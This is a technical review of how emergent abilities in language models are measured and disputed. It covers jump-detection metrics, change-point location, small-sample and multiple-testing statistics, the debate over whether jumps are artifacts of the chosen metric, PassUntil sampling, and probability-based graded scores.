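Suppose five models score 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60. The range is 0.60 and the steps are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.58. The median squared step is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01, so breakthroughness is 0.60/0.01 = 60. The mean squared step is about 0.084, and its square root is about 0.29, so linearity is about 0.60/0.29 = 2.1. If the models instead score 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, every step is 0.15 and both scores are 0.60/0.15 = 4. The two scores differ in the first series because the 0.58 step dominates the mean but doesn't affect the median.

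Steps close to zero easily inflate breakthroughness. If the first series were 0, 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.60, it would look the same on a graph, but breakthroughness would be 600 while linearity would hardly change. If more than half the steps were exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero. On a test with 200 items, one lucky answer adds 0.005 to a score, so differences of this size between weak models are mostly luck. Both scores also ignore the size of the rise. A series of 0, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.006 also has a breakthroughness of 60, although the best model succeeds on fewer than 1% of items. A suite should report the range next to the score and count a rise only if the range reaches a set minimum.

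Gaps in the ladder have an even larger effect. For the twenty-token exact-match curve in the table above, breakthroughness is about 3.6, slightly below the value of 4 for a straight line. Removing the model with 10^11 parameters raises it to about 37. Linearity also depends on the number of models. For a curve that never falls, it lies between the square root of the number of steps (one sudden rise) and the number of steps (a straight line), or between 2 and 4 for five models. Neither score allows a fair comparison between ladders of different lengths or spacing. Schaeffer and his co-authors used breakthroughness to search BIG-bench, but noted that a high value only suggests emergence and also checked a list of hand-labelled cases.

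### Locating the jump

To test whether several tasks jump at the same scale, researchers need a rule for locating each jump. Aoyama and colleagues describe three rules in use: the point where the curve is steepest, the first point where the score passes a threshold, and a piecewise-linear fit. For the piecewise-linear fit, they fit three connected straight lines to the early plateau, the climb and the late plateau, and take the point where the first two lines meet as the start of the change.

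These rules give different answers even for a perfectly measured curve. Suppose a score follows a symmetrical S-curve on a logarithmic axis, from 2% at 1 billion parameters to 98% at 100 billion. The curve is steepest at 10 billion parameters and passes 10% at 2.7 billion, while a fit with a ramp between two flat lines puts the start of the climb at about 2 billion. All three values are defensible, but using the steepest point for one task and the 10% crossing for another would make identical curves appear to rise at different scales.

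Thresholds are hard to compare across metrics because 10% accuracy has no natural equivalent in log-probability. One solution is to set each threshold at a fixed fraction of the curve's total rise. The steepest-slope method needs a correction for uneven spacing between model sizes, since a 26-fold increase in parameters will usually change the score more than a twofold one. Dividing each change in score by the difference in the logarithm of scale corrects for this, but no method can show where in a wide gap between sizes the change happened.

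The metric can also shift the point at which a sudden change appears. Aoyama and colleagues tracked copying with four measures on the same run. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the correct one can rise from last place to second without changing accuracy.

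Statistical change-point methods are more elaborate but do not always agree. Manna and colleagues applied two of them to the difference in perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The first compares the average before each checkpoint with the average after it, while the second looks for a split that leaves each segment as uniform as possible. For sentences with causative verbs, the first method placed the change at update 30,000 and the second at update 8,200, in a run whose last checkpoint was at update 30,800. Across the nine categories in which the model first preferred the ungrammatical sentences and later the grammatical ones, the average locations were about 20,400 for the first method and 7,000 for the second. The first method often chose points near the ends of the run. It gives no extra weight to longer segments, so a few unusual checkpoints at one end can produce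 the largest difference in averages.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, deal with such disagreements by requiring three methods to agree. They score 49 language models on emotional support conversations. They count a change as "strong emergence" only if a curve fit with a break, a change-point search and a search for a bend in a smoothed curve all detect it, each with less than a 1% chance of such a result when no change has occurred. This protects against the quirks of any one method, but all three use the same scores, so a bad test or a gap in the ladder can still make them all wrong.

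### Why a few models cannot support a break-point fit

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for curves whose rate of progress changes. With one break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))^(−c1 × f1)

Here x is scale and y is the score or error. The constant a is the limit that y approaches at very large scale, b sets the height of the curve, and c0 is the slope before the break on a graph with logarithmic axes. The break occurs at d1, c1 is the change in slope, and a smaller f1 makes that change more abrupt. On three quarters of the language curves tested, this formula predicted y at larger scales more accurately than any of four simpler ones.

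A formula with one break has six unknown constants, and each further break adds three. If small models are known to guess at random, c0 is zero and b follows from a and the chance score, which leaves four constants. A ladder of four models gives only four scores, so even this reduced formula has as many unknowns as data points. A fit that passes through all four points would be no evidence for a break, because no point would be left to test it. Three models cannot determine the position of the break. Two straight lines that meet at an unknown point also have four unknowns: a height, two slopes and the position of the corner.

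The ladder also needs several models on each side of the suspected break, because a fit based on the early side alone cannot be expected to find it. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers using different amounts of training data. The break came at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve accurately only after including runs with at least 720. Each point was an average over more than 1,000 training runs, so noise alone doesn't explain the difficulty. A fitted break may also be gentle, so researchers should check c1 and f1 before calling it a jump.

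### Zeros, guessing and ceilings

A model that scores zero may still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so zero successes in n items are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

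For example, Huang (2026) reports in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, got none of 200 simple sums right. Huang calculated an uncertainty range of 0% to 0% by repeatedly drawing new samples from the 200 results. Every result was a failure, so every new sample scored zero. Under the 3/n rule, the true success rate could be as high as 1.5%.

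Designers can use the rule in reverse to calculate how many items they need. In the invented twenty-token example, the model with 10^10 parameters has a true success rate of 1.8%, so it needs about 165 items for a 95% chance of at least one success. The next smaller model succeeds three times in a million, so it would need almost a million items. At that point it is more practical to use a graded metric or to sample answers until one succeeds.

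Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem at the guessing level, where scores vary randomly much more than they do near zero. Keeping the upper 95% confidence limit within 2 points of the score takes roughly 1,270 items for a model that scores exactly 25% on a four-option test, but 150 items for a model that scores zero on a written test. Improvements near the guessing level are therefore easy to miss. Scores far below that level usually reflect something other than a lack of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found that some of their small retrained models scored near 0% on MMLU because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. Recording the share of valid answers as a separate metric helps to distinguish learning the format from gaining knowledge.

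Graded metrics have chance levels too. Aoyama and colleagues measured how strongly a component attended to the token it should copy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that can attend to only four tokens will often score high by luck. In their simulations, its score had to exceed 0.72 to be unlikely by chance, compared with 0.16 for a model that can attend to sixteen.

Accuracy has little room to rise once it is near 100%. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of Huang's copying examples correctly, but the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Larger models could assign the right word a much higher probability with almost no effect on accuracy. If half the models in a series are at the ceiling and the other half are at the floor, the curve contains at most one informative step, and the designer needs harder and easier versions of the task.

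### Testing many curves at once

Eight tasks, five metrics and three model families produce 120 curves, before any change of threshold. If a test for jumps gives a false alarm on 5% of smooth curves, it will give about six false alarms on 120 smooth curves. If the curves were independent, the chance of no false alarms would be about 0.2%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each curve has to meet a limit of 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. This keeps the chance of even one false jump below 5%, but it may reject real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no jump. It then finds the last one whose p-value is no greater than its rank times 0.05/120, and accepts that result and all those before it. The tenth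 result, for example, can qualify with a p-value of up to about 0.0042. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false jumps among the accepted results to 5% or less. Huang and colleagues used both corrections in their study of emotional support.

"No jump" should mean smooth progress, because a test against no progress at all would count steady improvement as a jump. Researchers can fit a smooth curve to each task, simulate scores from it with the real number of items, and apply their entire procedure to the simulated scores. The false-alarm rate is the share of simulations in which the procedure detects a jump. They should simulate all the metrics from the same artificial answers, since five metrics applied to the same outputs are not five independent tests. The number of simulations also limits how small a p-value can be. Huang calculated p-values as (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k of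 B random comparisons match or exceed the real result. With 1,000 comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is too large to meet the Bonferroni limit for 120 curves. Meeting that limit would take about 2,400 comparisons.

### Controls and choices made in advance

A suite that finds no jumps under graded metrics may be unable to detect them, so it should include a task with a known abrupt change. Copying a repeated random sequence is a good candidate for ladders made of training checkpoints, because performance on it changes abruptly under both graded and pass-or-fail metrics. Aoyama and colleagues found a formula for when this change happens, which depends on batch size and the length of text the model reads at once, but not noticeably on model size. For batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each, the formula predicts the change at about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion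 tokens. If the suite doesn't detect a jump near that point, its checkpoints or methods are too coarse.

The choice is harder for ladders of fully trained models. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around like hours on a clock), chemical elements, French–English translation and phonetic transliteration as tasks where performance jumped even with partial credit. These are reasonable candidates, but the curves come from a few widely spaced models, and the suite is partly meant to test whether such jumps are real.

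The opposite control adds an artificial threshold to a task on which models improve smoothly, as Schaeffer and his co-authors did with image tasks. A simple version counts the passages of ordinary text on which a model's loss is below some cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the count should jump while the average loss falls smoothly, and moving the cut-off should move the jump. If the suite's analysis also shows a jump in the average loss, that jump is an artifact of the analysis.

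Researchers can guard against chance findings by splitting the test items in half, looking for jumps in one half and confirming them in the other. Huang used a similar split in a different kind of ablation, which switched off parts of GPT-2 small to see which ones mattered for copying. The five most important parts in one half of the data also had a large effect in the other. But splitting the items cannot show whether a jump would recur in a newly trained model, because both halves test the same models.

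Before anyone looks at the curves, researchers should write down the task list, metric formulas, thresholds, minimum rise, location method, correction and rules for excluding faulty items. Otherwise they can keep adjusting these choices until a jump appears or disappears. Huang and colleagues registered their hypotheses beforehand and reported every test, including the failures. In Huang's study, the five selected parts at first seemed to matter more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078). A larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance gave p = 0.274, and Huang concluded that the difference was not robust.

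## Do the best-known jumps disappear under other metrics or finer measurement?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested some of the best-known jumps by changing the metric, while Hu and colleagues kept pass-or-fail scoring and measured success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. Both studies used models that are now old, and later work has confirmed some of the results and revised others.

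### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo chose arithmetic because it was the standard example of a jump and because anyone could query OpenAI's models. They had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most probable token, and at temperature 1, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

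The first of three predictions drawn from the formula for exact match was that scores on the same answers would improve smoothly under a metric that counts wrong tokens. When the correct answer had four or five digits, scores jumped under exact match but improved steadily from each model to the next under token edit distance.

Second, they predicted that small models would have low accuracy rather than none. With more test questions, all four models scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match. Third, they predicted that each extra digit in the answer would multiply the exact-match score by about the same fraction and add about the same number of wrong digits on average. The results roughly followed this pattern.

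These results show that the smaller models were improving while exact match stayed near zero, but they show less clearly how the models improved. A random guess at a four-digit answer is right about once in 9,000 tries. A model that always got the first and last digits right and guessed the middle two would be right once in 100 tries without being able to add. It would also have a better edit distance than a model that guessed every digit. A full procedure for addition might therefore have appeared only in the largest model, and with a 26-fold gap between the last two models, these four points can't show whether it appeared suddenly.

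### The metrics behind the BIG-bench jumps

The researchers then looked for jumps in BIG-bench. They reasoned that a jump on a task should appear under every reasonable metric if it comes from the models, but only under some if it comes from the scoring. They calculated the breakthroughness score for the combinations of task, metric and model family. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench lists as preferred.

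The cases that Wei had labelled by hand involved only 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a university news article about the work, gives the total as 29 metrics, but the paper itself says 39.)

Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. At least eight of the 39 metrics have names such as "gender bias score" or "fairness", and there is little reason to expect a bias score to jump when a model acquires an ability. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics, which the paper does not report. If they made up 90% of all the combinations, they would account for about 90% of the jumps even if the choice of metric had no effect. Tasks that BIG-bench scores in several ways provide stronger evidence, because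 their jumps mostly did not appear under the other metrics.

Some metrics that give partial credit can also produce jumps. One of the five was ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures how much of a reference text reappears, in the same order, in the model's answer. In simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token, for example from 5% to 10%, made this score fall sharply. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, compares runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results. A correct three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words. If a test suite uses such metrics as its partial-credit alternatives, a jump could appear to survive the change of metric only because the new metric also produces jumps.

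Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this more directly with the LaMDA models. They selected tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice accuracy and re-scored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This result applies only to the selected tasks and one model family, and later work found turning points on MMLU and C-Eval that remained under the Brier score.

### Creating jumps in image models

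Besides the picture-rebuilding experiment, the researchers created artificial jumps in handwriting recognition, using two kinds of handwriting. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise single characters, and accuracy rose with size without any surprising jump. They then counted a success only when a network recognised every character in a set. Under this rule, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly, especially when the graph showed only a few network sizes.

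The arithmetic is the same as for long answers. If three networks recognise 50%, 80% and 95% of single digits, they get ten digits in a row right about 0.1%, 11% and 60% of the time. The experiments confirm that a strict metric can produce a jump in real networks of several designs. They cannot show that the jumps in language models had the same cause, because many causes can produce a curve of the same shape.

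### How far the 2023 claim goes

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" makes a weaker claim in its final version than in its April 2023 preprint. The preprint called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The final version, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, says that metric choice is possibly responsible for some of the claimed cases. It also accepts that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric.

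The published paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. It adds that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that, to its authors' knowledge, no study had examined whether human judgements of quality have their own thresholds.

The paper says only that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, but Stanford HAI quotes Schaeffer as saying of artificial general intelligence, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support this stronger claim, because they re-scored existing models and never used small language models to forecast the score of a larger one.

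### Does partial credit matter if users need the whole answer?

The main objection is that pass-or-fail metrics often measure what people want. A smoother curve under edit distance does not make a model useful any earlier. Wei adds that developers work to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so he would keep the metrics that best reflect the desired behaviour, even if they produce jumps.

Wei would consider it very significant if a smoother, graded score on small models could predict when exact match will rise, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His team had found that the loss improved on small models whose accuracy was flat, but this had not helped them predict the later rise in accuracy. He suggested testing the idea by using small models to predict a large model's loss, then converting that loss into an exact-match score. On some tasks, performance gets worse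 over several model sizes before rising suddenly, and he doubted that any change of metric would make those curves smooth or predictable.

Hu and colleagues similarly objected that the smoothness of another metric cannot explain why exact match itself rises suddenly. Havlík (2025) argues on philosophical grounds in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that choosing a continuous metric does not change the fact that a model has acquired an ability. He also thinks it would be unfortunate if the debate came down to how steep a curve must be to count as emergence.

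The Stanford researchers replied in *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM) that all-or-nothing scoring can mislead the people who build and use models. Koyejo argues that benchmarks without partial credit may lead to bad decisions. Schaeffer gives the example of 100 basketball players who each take 100 shots and must make 90 to pass. If one player passes and the others fall just short, the success rate is 1%, although the average player makes about 88 shots. The article also discusses how to score an excellent summary with one factual error. However, all-or-nothing scoring may suit a sum such as 1 + 1 = 2, according to the article, and arithmetic was the leading example of a jump.

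Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. Exact match shows when a model becomes reliable enough for someone who needs a complete answer, and re-scoring doesn't change when that happens. A graded metric can show whether the model was already improving before then. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain every jump, because some remain even for one-step predictions or under continuous metrics.

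### Sampling until a model succeeds

One way to answer the objection is to keep the pass-or-fail metric but measure the success rate more finely. An ordinary test takes one answer per question, so on 41 questions it cannot record any success rate between zero and 2.4%. A model with a true rate of 0.26% would fail every question on about nine out of ten such tests.

Hu and colleagues developed a method called PassUntil, in which the model answers a question repeatedly until it has given r correct answers. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. A model that needs 5,000 attempts to succeed twice has an estimated rate of 2/5,000, or 0.04%. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 to save computing time and allowed at most 10,000 attempts on each HumanEval programming problem and 100,000 on each question from other tests.

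In a first trial, they gave four small, publicly available models two BIG-bench tasks: guessing a film from emoji and working out dates from a short description. The tasks were hard for these models, but on most questions at least one of 10,000 attempts was correct. Larger samples could therefore measure differences between models that were not visible when single-attempt scores were near zero.

The estimate r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. When r is small, it is too high on average because an early lucky success produces a very large estimate. If the true rate is 1%, the estimates average about 4.7% with r = 1 and about 1.9% with r = 2. The formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) has the correct average but requires at least two successes. The bias in r/K may not affect all of the results. The success rates the paper lists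 for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, so the researchers may have used a fixed number of attempts there.

Lucky guesses are another problem when success rates are tiny. The researchers counted a film as correctly named if its title appeared anywhere in the output, which made titles such as "It" far too easy. Small and large models succeeded about equally often on such questions. The researchers removed nine of the 50 film questions for this reason, and three of the 50 date questions because the text already contained the answer. They did not apply the method to multiple-choice tests, where random guesses are right so often that they would hide small improvements.

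### Predicting a larger model's success rate

Hu and colleagues assumed that the success rate follows exp(−c × N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives c × N^(−α). Taking the logarithm again gives

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α × log N

If the formula is right, plotting the left side against log N gives a straight line with slope −α. For the invented twenty-token answers from earlier, −log(success rate) is 40, 12.6, 4, 1.26 and 0.4 for the five models. Their logarithms are 3.7, 2.5, 1.4, 0.2 and −0.9, which fall by about 1.15 from one model to the next, so the flat stretch and the steep climb of the original curve now lie on the same straight line.

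The method still cannot measure very low success rates, despite the phrase "infinite resolution" in the paper's title. The smallest model in the invented example would succeed about four times in 10^18 attempts, so it would still score zero with a limit of 100,000 attempts.

To test the formula, the researchers trained two series of seven models each, ranging from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained one series on code and the other on a mixture of code and ordinary text. In each series, they used the six smaller models to predict the success rate of the largest, with both of the fitting methods described earlier.

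| Test | Training text | One curve for the test | One curve per question | Actual rate | Error, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 0.06550 | 0.05987 | 0.05990 | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 0.05191 | 0.04402 | 0.04279 | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.00377 | 0.00352 | 0.00346 | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.002381 | 0.003112 | 0.002608 | +19% |

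Separate curves help because questions differ greatly in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the one with 1.5 billion parameters. On another, it was zero for the first three models and reached only 0.8% by the sixth. When a question had too few successes to fit a curve, the researchers predicted the larger model's loss on the correct answer, then converted that loss into a success rate using the relationship between the two on easier questions.

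This is close to the two-step test Wei had suggested, although Hu and colleagues warn that loss alone is not enough. Questions with the same loss can have different success rates, so researchers have to measure both before converting one into the other.

The 0.05% error in the first row is partly luck. Even with 1,600 attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval problems, random variation could easily change the measured rate by a few tenths of a percent of its value. The same method was off by 2.9% on the same test for the second series. The researchers were also predicting across only a small increase in scale, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much compute.

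The Emoji Movie result matters most for the debate about jumps because researchers had often cited this task as an example of one. Hu and colleagues showed that success was already increasing with size in models that would ordinarily score zero. But their largest model succeeded only 0.26% of the time, which would still look like the flat part of an ordinary curve, so they could not test whether the same line continues through the steep part.

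### Growth that speeds up

Not every task followed a straight line. Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must learn an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt. One task is to rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and another is to copy a list of letters unchanged. On five tasks, the line bent downwards, meaning −log(success rate) fell by an increasing factor as the models grew. The researchers call this "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest one or two models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the line's shape.

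Multi-step reasoning alone would not produce this pattern. As shown earlier, if each step follows its own power law, progress slows to the pace of the hardest step, so the line bends upwards instead.

Hu and colleagues suggested that a model may contain several "circuits", or internal routes to an answer, and succeed if any one of them works well. The next table shows an invented example with four models of increasing size. The first route might rely on memorised fragments and the second on a general rule. Lower values of −log(success rate) are better.

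| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First route, −log(success rate) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Second route, −log(success rate) | 64 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Better route, −log(success rate) | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Success rate with the better route | 0.03% | 1.8% | 37% | 88% |

The bottom value for the better route falls by a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, although each route follows an exact power law. Someone extrapolating from only the first two models would predict success rates of 14% and 37% for the next two, but the actual rates are 37% and 88%. The researchers warn that any curve fitted to early progress could fail in this way if a stronger route takes over in larger models. This would be a safety concern if the ability were dangerous.

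There is little evidence for such routes. The researchers found that a curve assuming two routes fit the results better than a straight line, but the curve had twice as many adjustable constants and they had at most seven models to fit it to. They did not look for the routes inside the models, and they describe their test of the hypothesis as superficial.

Differences in difficulty between questions could also produce part of the pattern. The researchers fitted one curve to each of these tasks, reasoning that questions written to test a single skill might not vary much in difficulty. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that −log(success rate) falls tenfold from each model to the next on every question. If its values for three successive models are 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on the easy questions and 10, 1 and 0.1 on the hard ones, the average success rates are 18%,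 64% and 95%. The −log of these averages falls by a factor of 3.7 and then 8.4, so progress appears to speed up even though it follows a straight line on each question.

This effect depends on the mix of questions and on how well the models are doing, so it may not explain all five tasks. With only 20 questions per task, though, a few unusually easy ones could strongly affect the results. On one task, where the examples used a minus sign to mean addition (10 − 10 = 20), larger models tended to do worse. Accelerated emergence is therefore a plausible exception to the straight-line rule, but the evidence comes from small models and small tests. The researchers fitted these curves after collecting the results and did not try to use them to predict a larger model's performance.

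### What later work confirmed and revised

Later studies support the idea that pass rates can follow regular curves, but they also show how far ahead those curves can reliably predict. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested eight sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with saved training checkpoints. They used 128 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test and 128 competition problems from the MATH test. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 10,000.

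They then left out the model trained with the most compute and tried to predict its results on GSM8K from the others. Whether the model was allowed one attempt or 100, the predictions became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. The error in −log(pass rate) was then about 10%. For a true pass rate of 5%, an error of that size would mean a prediction of about 3.7% or 6.7%. This is a much longer extrapolation than Hu and colleagues attempted, but forecasts from smaller models were poor.

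Schaeffer and colleagues also had to add a constant to the formula. For a single attempt at each GSM8K problem, the constant was about 2, which would cap the pass rate at roughly 14% regardless of compute. This cap cannot be general, because the larger models that Krajewski and colleagues trained on a different mixture of text scored well above it. With about 100 or more attempts per problem, the constant was close to zero and the simpler formula fitted. The straight line in Hu and colleagues' work may therefore depend on the model family and the number of attempts allowed per problem.

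The same study partly answers Wei's question about smoother metrics. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to a correct worked solution, and this was closely related to its pass rate. Using this graded metric made the fitted relationship more stable, and it stayed nearly the same even when they used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the final predictions were about as accurate as those based on compute alone.

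Krajewski and colleagues found that a formula predicting accuracy directly from compute extrapolated better than the two-step method, which predicts a graded score and then converts it into accuracy. The two-step method did worse because it adds the errors of both steps. They also extended their formula to repeated attempts on programming problems. After fitting it to smaller models with up to 32 attempts, they predicted the remaining results with an average relative error of about 8%.

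Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues have since refined the advice they gave in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023). According to Communications of the ACM, they reported in 2024 that even a more nuanced multiple-choice score works less well if it is based only on the correct answer and leaves out the wrong ones.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) treats additional attempts at each question as a form of help that makes a test easier. It fits one formula to results for different model sizes and numbers of attempts, then uses it to predict accuracy with a single attempt. These predictions generally improved on a standard forecast but did worse than the paper's main method, which combines several forecasts.

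*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found statistical flaws in the usual ways of fitting these curves, especially when data are scarce, and proposed giving harder problems a larger share of a limited number of attempts. PassUntil does this automatically because it stops early on easy questions.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per question give only limited information about how difficulty varies across a test, so extending a curve beyond n attempts requires an assumption about that variation. Suppose a model gets 1% of answers right with one attempt per question. That result cannot distinguish a model with a 1% chance on every question from one that always solves 1% of the questions and never solves the rest. With 100 attempts per question, the first model would solve about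 63% of the questions, while the second would still solve 1%.

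## Which jumps survive graded metrics across many tasks?

Repeated sampling is of little use on multiple-choice tests, where guesses are often right, so researchers who want a finer measurement use the model's probabilities instead. They can turn these probabilities into several graded metrics. Scores rise with scale almost without interruption under some of these metrics, but are nearly as irregular as accuracy under others. A jump's disappearance under a graded metric therefore means little unless we know which metric was used.

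### From log-probability to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, broke the calculation of multiple-choice accuracy into steps and checked how closely scores still followed compute after each one:

1. The model gives the right answer a log-probability, in competition with everything else it could have written.
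2. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share. Text that is not on the list drops out.
4. The shares determine the Brier score. They also determine accuracy, which is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

Researchers tested five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across each family's models and checkpoints.

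On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Step 2 cannot change a rank correlation, because taking the exponential keeps the scores in the same order. After step 3, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75. The Brier score did about as well as the share, and accuracy did worse than both. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. For each of the three kinds of correlation tested, the same ranking of metrics held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

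A large part of the damage therefore happens when the wrong options enter the calculation, before any pass-or-fail rule is applied. In this invented example, three models of increasing size answer a question with two options, and the remaining probability goes to text that is neither option.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
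| Probability of the wrong option | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log-probability of the right option | −3.00 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| Share of the right option | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Brier score, summed over both options (0 is perfect) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right option becomes four times as probable between the small and the medium model, but the wrong option's probability grows even faster, so the medium model switches to the wrong option. A plot of the log-probability shows steady progress, while a plot of any of the last three rows shows a decline followed by a recovery.

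Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to the right answer on a question with four options. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong options, the model gets the question right, but if it is all on one wrong option, the model gets it wrong. Moving probability between wrong options affects accuracy only when one of them competes with the right answer for the highest probability, so there is no reason to expect these shifts to cancel out.

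Schaeffer and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities of the wrong options were predictable. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. But among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate curve for each wrong option on each question, and leave open whether such curves would extrapolate.

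The correlations measure how consistently scores rise with compute, not how suddenly. A score that climbs evenly and one that rises slowly and then jumps both have a rank correlation of 1 with compute, as long as neither ever falls. The study therefore provides evidence about unpredictability, the half of the 2022 definition that the 2023 re-scoring did little to address, but not about sharpness.

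Accuracy's correlation is also limited for a reason unrelated to wrong options, which is that accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. If a model family gets a question wrong up to some checkpoint and right at every later one, and a fraction f of the checkpoints comes after the change, the correlation is about √(3f(1 − f)). That is at most 0.87, and it is below 0.75 if the change comes in the first or last quarter of the ladder. Some questions therefore fall below the 0.75 threshold even though the model family switches from wrong to right only once. This does not explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the share is a continuous score.

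### Wrong answers become more probable too

The log-probability of the right answer may be the smoothest metric partly because it measures something easier than the task. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. As the models grew, perplexity fell on both the right and the wrong options. They had expected perplexity on the wrong options to rise, since those options are mostly false.

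Larger models even had a lower perplexity on passages in which every word fragment was random. Xia and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at continuing in the style of the preceding text, even when it is meaningless. Some of the steady improvement on right answers presumably has the same cause, and a model could improve in this way without getting any better at choosing between right and wrong options. Accuracy on the 74 tasks rose as the perplexities of right and wrong options gradually moved apart.

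If a jump disappears when the task is scored only by the log-probability of the right answer, this therefore shows that the models were changing but doesn't explain the jump away. Wei's team also found such changes on its three multiple-choice tasks in 2022. A stricter test uses a graded metric that includes the wrong options, such as the margin between the right option and the strongest wrong one.

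*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applies a graded metric, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, to pre-training checkpoints. Performance on a specially built set of tests swung during training, and the swings remained under the graded metric and when performance was plotted against compute. Performance was stable on ten common datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment classification and maths word problems. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore can't explain the swings, but they are not a general jump, because they reverse and affect only some tests.

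### Four datasets that stayed at chance

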